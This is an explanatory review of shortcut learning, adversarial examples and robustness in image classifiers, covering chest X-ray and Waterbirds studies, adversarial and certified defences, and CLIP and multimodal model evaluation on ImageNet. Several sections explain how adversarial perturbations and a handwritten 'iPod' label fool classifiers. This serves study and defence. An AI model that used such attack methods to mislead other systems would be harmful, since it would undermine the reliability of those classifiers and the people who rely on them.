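Hospitals differ in the scanners and processing they use for chest X-rays, and in the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than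 99.9 per cent of the X-rays.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. Sorting the X-rays from the first two systems by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

The hospital an image comes from is evidence of how likely pneumonia is, much as grass is evidence for a golf cart. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows the hospital and needs to know which of its patients have pneumonia. A high score on the combined images is weak evidence that a model can identify those patients. Testing each hospital separately removes the advantage of recognizing the hospital, because it is then the same for every image.

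The problem was even stronger in COVID-19 datasets. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined collections in which X-rays of infected patients came from different sources than those of other patients, so networks could do well by recognising the source. The networks were very accurate on held-out images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps, which mark the regions that an explanation method credits for a prediction, often highlighted text markers and image edges as well as the lungs.

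### Training against a known cue

If developers know the cue, they can adjust training to account for it. Researchers usually test such methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can be accurate on average and still fail on that group. Researchers therefore also report the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

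Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group-robust training, minimizes the highest average loss of any group $g$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \text{average loss on group } g,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In practice, the method gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss at each stage of training. A large network can simply memorise the 56 unusual images, however. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is nothing left to correct, although new waterbirds on land are still misclassified. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needs strong weight decay or early stopping to prevent this.

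Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method that needs less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They kept the features of a network trained in the ordinary way and trained only a new final layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds this raised accuracy on the worst group from about 75 to 93 per cent, slightly above the 91 per cent they list for group-robust training. The original network must therefore have learned features of the birds as well as the backgrounds, and its final layer had given the backgrounds too much weight. This also helps explain why SpuFix can work without changing the earlier layers.

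Both methods lower average accuracy when the test images have the same mix of backgrounds as the training images. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it falls from about 98 per cent to 94 with the new final layer and to slightly under 94 with group-robust training. A drop is expected, because the model gives up a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time. Both methods also require someone to identify the cue and record it for each image. Group-robust training needs these records for the whole training set, while the new final layer needs them only for a smaller set.

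Waterbirds is an easy case because it has one known cue and fairly large birds. Fatima and colleagues tested existing remedies on their pasted ImageNet objects, with groups defined by size, position and background, and found no considerable gains for the worst groups. Correcting for one cue can also increase a network's reliance on another, according to earlier work that Stojnić and colleagues cite. In their own experiments on camera and compression traces, however, training a correction on compression alone also reduced sensitivity to traces it had not targeted.

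## Small image changes that reverse the answer

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that a classifier changes its answer. If $x$ is an image with label $y$, and the classifier $f$ gets it right, the alteration $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad |\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is usually 4/255 or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each value can move by at most four or eight of its 256 levels. Some researchers instead limit the square root of the summed squares of the changes, which permits larger changes to a few pixels. Researchers who use either limit assume that a person would give the altered image the same label as before, but the formula includes no test of this. A conspicuous change, such as a written word stuck to an object, falls outside the definition.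 The noise and blur of ImageNet-C also fall outside it, because nobody chooses them to mislead a particular network.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". The researchers searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a wrong class of their choice, and found one for every image they tried. AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The changes to these photographs averaged 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a standard 8-bit image.

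Such images also misled networks that had not been used to make them. In one test on handwritten digits, images were altered so that one network misclassified all of them. A second network misclassified 20.3 per cent of these images, but only 5 per cent of images with random noise more than four times as strong. The effect varied a good deal between networks, and a third network misclassified only 2.7 per cent of the altered images.

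### The linear account

Researchers initially attributed this weakness to the complicated, irregular functions that deep networks compute. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that a plain weighted sum has the same weakness if it has enough inputs.

Suppose a program computes the lead of "dog" over "cat" as a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a photograph, and that every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The lead is 2, as in the running example. Now lower each value that has a positive weight by 1/255, and raise each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the lead by only about 0.00004, but all of them push in the same direction, so the total is

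$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

The lead drops from 2 to -3.9, and the answer becomes "cat". In general, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Random noise does much less harm because its changes have random signs and mostly cancel out, typically moving the lead by about 0.015.

The example depends on the lead being small. Weights of this size could produce a lead of several hundred if the image matched them perfectly, so a lead of 2 means the positive and negative contributions almost cancel. If leads grew in proportion to the number of inputs, tiny changes would matter less.

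For very small changes to an image, a deep network's gradient with respect to the pixels acts as a set of weights, even though the network is not itself a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same amount in a single step, raising or lowering each one according to the sign of this gradient. When the change was 0.25 of the full pixel range, a digit network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because the originals are nearly pure black and white. This account also offers a reason why images altered to fool one network can fool another, since networks trained on the same task may end up with similar weights.

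Real networks are less linear than this. ReLU networks are linear only within separate regions of the space of images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version do not lie in the same region, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the gradient can remain a useful guide, because a network's slope can change a little at each boundary and still point roughly the same way. Current tests take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, which would be unnecessary if networks were exactly linear.

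### Defects or predictive patterns

The linear account explains how small changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of these responses come from patterns that people do not notice but that do predict the class, even on new images. Another view is that the responses are defects of a particular network, caused by overfitting or too few training images. If so, better training should remove them without harming the network's performance.

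For two classes with labels $y$ of 1 and -1, they call a feature $g$ useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,g(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

If $y\,g(x)$ averages 0.3 and a permitted change can lower it by 0.5, the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not penalize using it, because the loss depends only on unaltered images.

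To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look completely mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on such images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They chose each new label at random in one version and gave every class a fixed replacement in the other, so that every dog might be labelled "horse". A network that learned to recognise the visible objects in this second version would misclassify every dog in the test.

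| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered images, fixed replacement labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A new network learned to recognise real dogs after training on images of other things, which had been changed slightly so that a first network classified them as dogs. It can only have learned this from the small changes, so they must contain something that real photographs of dogs share. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 per cent of the time. Restricted ImageNet has a few broad classes.

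They also ran the experiment in reverse. They started from unrelated images and altered them until an already robust network computed nearly the same features for them as for the original training images. A network trained on these altered images in the ordinary way was considerably resistant to adversarial examples, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data.

The online journal Distill invited six comments on the paper. Two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the experiments with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh considered another explanation, that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features from which the new network could learn. In a version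 with random labels, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88 per cent accuracy. He found no evidence of the effect with fixed replacement labels, where visible features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that misled one network but not ten others trained on the same images. They misled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for the usual kind. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. It had learned to give the visible objects their shifted labels, so these alterations contained no pattern that it could use.

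He also showed that adversarial examples can arise where no hidden pattern exists. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image.

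Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They said Nakkiran's result supported a link between such patterns and transfer, since the examples that taught a new network nothing also failed to mislead one. They added that networks trained with fixed replacement labels relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible objects. That finding seems to depend on the set-up. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary adversarial examples and a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the new network followed the visible object on 40.4 per cent of test images and the hidden pattern on 23.7 per cent. With a limit on the sum of the squared changes, it followed the hidden pattern on 33.2 per cent and the visible object on 27.3 per cent.

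Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them separately and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for those that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Researchers still disagree about how useful the hidden patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose features from them alone.

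### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the worst version of it that the limit permits:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

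For a weighted sum, the inner part can be solved exactly, and the worst change reduces the lead by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. In the example, the lead falls from 2 to -3.9, and the loss for the two classes rises from 0.13 to 3.92. Training can lower this loss by increasing the lead or by shrinking the weights. For the answer to stay "dog" at a lead of 2, the sizes of the weights would have to add up to less than 510, instead of 1,505.

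For a deep network, the training program has to approximate the permitted image change that raises the loss most. It typically changes the image in ten small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

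Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, which lowered its error on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86 to 90 per cent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. Adversarial training also slightly improved the network's accuracy on ordinary digits, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

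If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training should reduce accuracy somewhat, because it stops the network from using patterns that help on ordinary images. They also note that this loss is avoidable for some tasks. In some artificial examples, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it.

### Measured and certified robustness

Researchers measure robustness by attacking a network's test images and counting how many it still classifies correctly. This count is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might find harmful changes that this one missed. Some defences only make a particular attack fail. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out that a network trained against one kind of attack can also overfit to it. The standard test is therefore AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard,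 ranks networks by their AutoAttack results, but also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific defence if they lower a network's score.

Certified robustness is a proof that no permitted change to an image can alter the model's answer. For a weighted sum, the proof is simple arithmetic. If the lead is 2 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1,505, no change smaller than 2/1,505 per value (about a third of one brightness level) can reverse the answer. For deep networks, an exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so certificates rely on conservative bounds.

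As an example of a method with provable guarantees, RobustBench cites work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common class has probability $p$, above one half, then no change can alter the answer as long as the square root of its summed squares is below

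$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is only a fifth of a brightness level each. The program has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than absolutely.

For the same network and limit on image changes, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack. A wide gap may mean the attacks are too weak, the proof is too loose, or both.

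### The best results and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network for three of the tests. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all listed networks with an available ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design.

| Dataset | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average loss, same design |
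|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet-1k | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The most robust ImageNet network misclassifies about a fifth of ordinary images and nearly two fifths of images under attack. The limit on image changes is half as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, so the two robust accuracies aren't directly comparable. All of these figures are measured, not certified. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and better networks may exist outside it.

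Bunzel also reports larger losses, such as 17.9 points on ImageNet, by comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network of any kind. This overstates the loss of accuracy from robustness, because the best ordinary network, CoCa, had extra training data and 29 of the 30 robust networks did not. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, though it may understate the loss on ImageNet, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from their original training recipes even where improved recipes exist.

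### Limits to scaling

Ordinary networks classify nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, yet even the most robust network on the leaderboard is wrong on a quarter of them under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more images would close this gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

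$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. The formula also allowed for the quality of the artificial images, since better images lowered the loss.

The study showed that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it had seen. A network with less than a third as many weights did better for the same amount of computation, and a larger run reached 73.7 per cent under AutoAttack. But the study's formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The best network had used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. It also assumes one family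 of networks and one way of training them. The current record of 75.3 per cent belongs to a network of the same design as the study's that was modified after training, and the formula does not cover the gain from that change.

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 altered test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team tried to classify them, with GPT-4 as a fourth participant. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. The match may be partly luck, because few people took part and the prediction is a long extrapolation.

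The altered images themselves are better evidence. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. In 39 per cent of these, most participants saw the same wrong object as the network. A limit of 8/255 therefore does not guarantee that a person's answer stays the same, and a network that disagrees with the original label on such an image has not clearly made a mistake. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so this may happen less often with larger photographs. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5 per cent and estimated human accuracy to 96.5 per cent, a gap of 17 points.

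## Classifiers that receive the list of classes as text

The final layer of a supervised classifier holds one weight vector per class, and training fixes both the vectors and the list. A vision-language model computes these vectors from text, so a user can type in a new list of classes and classify images without retraining the model, which researchers call zero-shot classification. CLIP made the method popular in 2021, and SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is one of its more accurate successors. Multimodal large language models (MLLMs) also accept a list as text, but they answer in words instead of scoring every class.

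### From a phrase to a weight vector

CLIP consists of two networks, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector $u$, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector $v$ with the same number of entries. To classify a photograph as a dog, a cat or a golf cart, a program encodes the photograph and three phrases, such as "a photo of a dog". It then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, multiplies it by a scale $s$ and applies softmax:

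$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\cos(u, v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(u, v_j)}}, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Suppose the similarities are 0.27 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.23 for golf cart. CLIP multiplies them by a scale that it learns in training, up to a limit of 100. At that limit, the scores are 27, 25 and 23. These are as far apart as the logits 3, 1 and -1, so the probabilities are again 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Without the scale, all three would be close to one third.

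The phrase vectors replace the weight vectors $w_k$ of an ordinary final layer, but they are all treated as having length one, and there are no constants $b_k$. The program can compute the phrase vectors once and reuse them for every image.

Each training step used 32,768 images with their captions. For each image, CLIP had to pick the right caption out of all 32,768, and for each caption the right image. Every step was therefore a classification task with a new list of classes and one image per class. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a network to write the captions word by word, but it was slow to learn to recognise ImageNet classes. A simpler network that predicted which words occur, in any order, learned three times as fast, and matching whole captions was four times as efficient as predicting their words in any order.

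SigLIP replaces the softmax in training with sigmoids, so each image-caption pair becomes a separate yes/no question. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept this loss, added several others, and trained on 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's original labels. The last row is for images 384 pixels wide, and the other rows are for images 224 or 256 pixels wide.

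| Image encoder | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| base (86 million weights) | 68.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| large (303 million weights) | 75.5% | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| giant (1 billion weights) | – | – | 85.0% |

The best earlier attempt that Radford and colleagues knew of, from 2017, had reached 11.5 per cent.

"Zero-shot" means that CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labelled images, but it had certainly trained on other images of golf carts. Radford and colleagues collected its training images using 500,000 search queries, which included every synset in WordNet, the source of ImageNet's classes.

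Classifying images from class names alone can be as accurate as training a classifier on several labelled images per class. Tschannen and colleagues trained a classifier on the giant model's features with ten labelled images per class. It correctly classified 82.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 85.0 per cent from the names alone. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a classifier trained on CLIP's features would need to match the accuracy CLIP achieved from the names. The estimate for ImageNet was 16. Across their datasets, the median was 5.4 and the range was from less than one to 184.

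### The list is editable but still closed

Softmax over phrases has the same limitation as softmax over fixed classes. If a photograph of a horse has similarities of 0.18 to "dog", 0.17 to "cat" and 0.20 to "golf cart", the classifier labels it "golf cart" with a probability of 0.84, as the supervised classifier did.

The user can now add "a photo of a horse" to the list without collecting photographs or training anything. If the phrase's similarity to the image is 0.28, the classifier assigns "horse" a probability above 0.999. But a photo of a cow would still be given a label from a list that doesn't include cows, as the horse was before. Adding the phrase "none of these" is unlikely to help, because the model only measures how well a phrase matches a picture, and few captions describe what a picture doesn't show. A threshold on the highest similarity can reject some unfamiliar images, with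 the same trade-offs as other rejection scores.

### Class names and prompt wording

The wording of the list affects accuracy because the text encoder receives no other information about the classes. ImageNet has two classes that can both be called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the encoder's vector for the word could equally represent an athlete. Single words are also rare as captions. Radford and colleagues found that putting each name into the phrase "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the vectors of 80 such phrases, including "a photo of a big …" and "a photo of a small …", added another 3.5 points. The averaging adds almost no computation in use, since the program stores only one average vector per class.

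OpenAI had also rewritten many of ImageNet's class names. Kisel and colleagues, in their study of ImageNet's flaws, measured how the rewritten names affected OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and then tried names of their own. Each accuracy below is for a single class, measured on its 50 validation images.

| Name | Accuracy | New name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
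| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |

In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a colour of horse, though most people know the word as the name of a plant. Because the classes compete for each image, renaming one can change the results for another. Renaming "coffeemaker" raised the accuracy of "espresso machine" from 50 to 72 per cent, although "espresso machine" kept its name. The gain for "notebook computer" may have come partly from a loss for "laptop", since the photographs in the two classes look alike.

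Kisel and colleagues found their class names by trial and error, so some of the gains may not carry over to other images. For example, "kayak" fits the validation images in the "canoe" class, but it would presumably do worse on the training images, most of which do show canoes.

Names can also be too narrow or too broad. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined a CLIP model. The right class was the model's top match for 64.2 per cent of test images and among its top five for 89.4 per cent. The model often labelled tuskers "Asian elephant", a name that includes the kind of animal. It also classified most of the balloons as airships. More specific names, such as "hot-air balloon", often fixed errors of this kind.

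### Three ways to score a language model

An MLLM returns text, so a tester has to decide which class the text stands for. In their March 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues compared three procedures on 31,250 validation images from 625 ImageNet classes, which excluded most wild animals.

- With free answers (the "open-world" test), the model names the main object without seeing a list. A text encoder then finds the class name closest to the answer.
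- With multiple choice, the model picks one of four class names, one of which is always the label.
- With the full list (the "closed-world" test), the prompt contains all 1,000 names, and the model has to return one of them.

In the full-list test, models sometimes return a name that is not on the list. Kisel and colleagues scored these answers once as errors and once after replacing each with the closest name on the list. The table uses ImageNet's original labels. The multiple-choice figures come from a sample of 625 images.

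| Model | Four options, random | Four options, hard | Full list | Full list, answers replaced | Free answer | Answers off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 85.8% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 79.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

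On the same 31,250 images, the giant version of SigLIP 2 classified 84.1 per cent correctly, and EVA-02, the best supervised network, 90.1 per cent. With Kisel and colleagues' corrected labels, accuracy was 82.4 per cent for GPT-4o, 87.1 per cent for SigLIP 2 and 90.0 per cent for EVA-02.

Multiple choice is far too easy when the wrong options are random. In a sample of 625 images, the original label was invalid for 88, yet GPT-4o chose it for almost all of those 88, presumably because the three alternatives were even less plausible. For a harder version, Kisel and colleagues used wrong options that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the label. Earlier researchers had chosen wrong options whose names are close in meaning to the label, which gives "typewriter keyboard" as an alternative to "computer keyboard" but also "shower cap" as an alternative to "lens cap". GPT-4o scored 95.9 per cent with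 options chosen by name in this way.

GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 were more accurate when given the full list of classes, while Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did better without it. More than a quarter of LLaVA-OneVision's answers were not on the list it was given, and replacing these with the closest listed names raised its accuracy by nine points. When a model answers without the list, its measured accuracy also depends on the program that matches its answers to classes. Qwen3-VL's accuracy ranged from 57.7 to 68.7 per cent, depending on the text encoder and phrasing used for matching. With the best encoder, putting the class names into phrases like CLIP's raised accuracy by 9.5 points.

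### Batches, order and answer format

To save money, a tester may send an MLLM several images in one request. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the full-list test fell from 42.6 per cent with one image per request to 34.9 per cent with five and 27.2 per cent with ten. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o changed by less than two percentage points. Accuracy fell most on images late in the request. LLaVA-OneVision classified 55.6 per cent of a set of 63 images correctly when each was sent alone, and 27.0 per cent when each was the fifth of five.

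Image order also affected the stronger models. When all ten images in a request had the same label, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 86.0 per cent and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5 to 77.0, because the models tended to give every image in a request the same answer. A tester who reads ImageNet folder by folder could therefore inflate a score by accident.

Asking for a class's number instead of its name lowered accuracy by 4 points for GPT-4o, 16 for Qwen3-VL and 35 for LLaVA-OneVision. Choices like this can affect accuracy more than the difference between two competing models does.

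### Why earlier studies disagreed

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten MLLMs and found all of them far less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. GPT-4 scored 60.6 per cent with the class names in its prompt, compared with 74.8 per cent for CLIP. Zhang and colleagues apparently gave the full list of classes to three commercial models, although Kisel and colleagues describe their own test as the first to use the full list. According to Kisel and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found that newer MLLMs came close to models like CLIP or surpassed them, and Conti and colleagues (2025) also found comparable performance.

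Much of the disagreement comes from how answers are scored. Liu and colleagues used multiple choice with at most 26 options. Zhang and colleagues counted a free answer as correct only if it contained the exact class name. On a dataset of 196 car models, GPT-4 scored 0.1 per cent this way and 58.2 per cent when it was given the list of classes. Conti and colleagues matched free answers to classes by similarity of meaning, which is more lenient, but they did not report results for ImageNet.

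The studies also tested different models. Kisel and colleagues attribute much of the reported weakness of MLLMs to bad labels and flawed tests, but a gap remains after their improvements to the scoring. With the corrected labels, the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 to 7.7 points. Replacing off-list answers gained GPT-4o only one point, and it is still behind SigLIP 2. Qwen3-VL is a clearer case because its image encoder is a SigLIP 2 model. Under the original labels, that SigLIP 2 model alone classified 83.3 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 68.7 per cent for Qwen3-VL.

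Zhang and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, retains the information needed to classify images. They trained a simple classifier on the features in the model's last layer. It was right on 77.1 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, while the best result they could get from LLaVA-1.5's own answers was 47.6 per cent. The network therefore still held most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but had not learned to use it in its answers. MLLMs were also more accurate on classes that appeared more often in their training data. After further training on ImageNet's labels, written out as text, LLaVA-1.5 reached 85.7 per cent. A single new layer on top of CLIP reached 85.2 per cent, so the large language model added very little on this task.

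### Errors that remain

An MLLM that answers "dog" for a picture of a border terrier is right, but ImageNet has no "dog" class, so the matching program will assign the answer to the class with the closest name. When Kisel and colleagues prompted models for free answers, they therefore asked for the most specific label and told the models to avoid words like "dog", "car" and "bird". Even when the prompt included the list of classes, 35 per cent of the GPT-4o answers that were not on the list were part of a listed name.

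Other off-list answers name classes that the tester never supplied, and these aren't always mistakes. GPT-4o answered "seagull" for one bird, and gulls are not on ImageNet's list. On images that show no listed class, GPT-4o gave an off-list answer 16.4 per cent of the time, three times its overall rate, and chose a listed class for the rest.

Text in an image can mislead a model that has learned to recognize written words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Anyone can do this with a pen and paper, without access to the model's weights.

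The same ability to read text usually helps when the writing is genuine. Volkov and colleagues marked 284 validation images where identifying the object requires reading text. Qwen3-VL was right on 91.5 per cent of these, compared with 76.0 per cent of all images with one valid class. SigLIP 2 was right on 96.5 per cent, compared with 89.1. EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, did worse on the text images, with 82.0 per cent compared with 88.8. These figures show that the newer models use text heavily, but they don't measure how often a false label would fool those models.

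Similar species remain difficult to tell apart, and average accuracy can hide this. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 159 expert-labelled pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and domestic ferrets. The table shows the percentage of each animal's pictures that a model classified correctly.

| Model | Weasel (26) | Mink (40) | Polecat (28) | Ferret (65) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full list | 100 | 95 | 18 | 100 | 84 |
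| Qwen3-VL, full list | 77 | 80 | 4 | 43 | 51 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 100 | 98 | 79 | 91 | 92 |
| EVA-02 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 60 | 81 |

GPT-4o appears more accurate than EVA-02 because ferrets are the most common animal in the set. If all four animals count equally, EVA-02 averages 86 per cent and GPT-4o 78. EVA-02 does poorly on ferrets, probably because many of the pictures labelled as polecats in its ImageNet training data actually show ferrets.

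### Cost, repeatability and small supervised classifiers

Qwen3-VL has 235 billion weights, of which it uses 22 billion at a time. Volkov and colleagues needed four to six H200 graphics processors to run it, but only a single older A100 for their smaller experiments. Yet the base version of SigLIP 2, whose image encoder has 86 million weights, is about seven points more accurate on the original labels than Qwen3-VL's free answers, even though only SigLIP 2's figure includes images that show no listed class.

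Forcing an MLLM to stay on the list can require even more computation. Zhang and colleagues did this by computing the probability of every class name in turn. With 1,000 classes, this takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a direct answer.

Commercial MLLMs also give less repeatable results. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on the same 625 images, with the randomness in its word choice set to zero. The average accuracy was 74.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.2 points, which suggests that single runs typically differed from the average by about half a point. The three open models gave identical answers each time. Volkov and colleagues add that a company may withdraw a commercial model, making the test impossible to repeat. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping a copy of a small classifier.

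A supervised classifier is still the better choice when the list of classes is stable and labelled photographs are available. On images with one valid class and a correct original label, Volkov and colleagues measured an accuracy of 96.9 per cent for EVA-02, 94.2 per cent for the giant version of SigLIP 2 and 80.9 per cent for GPT-5.4. They tested GPT-5.4 only with free-form answers, and it might have scored higher if given the list, as GPT-4o did.

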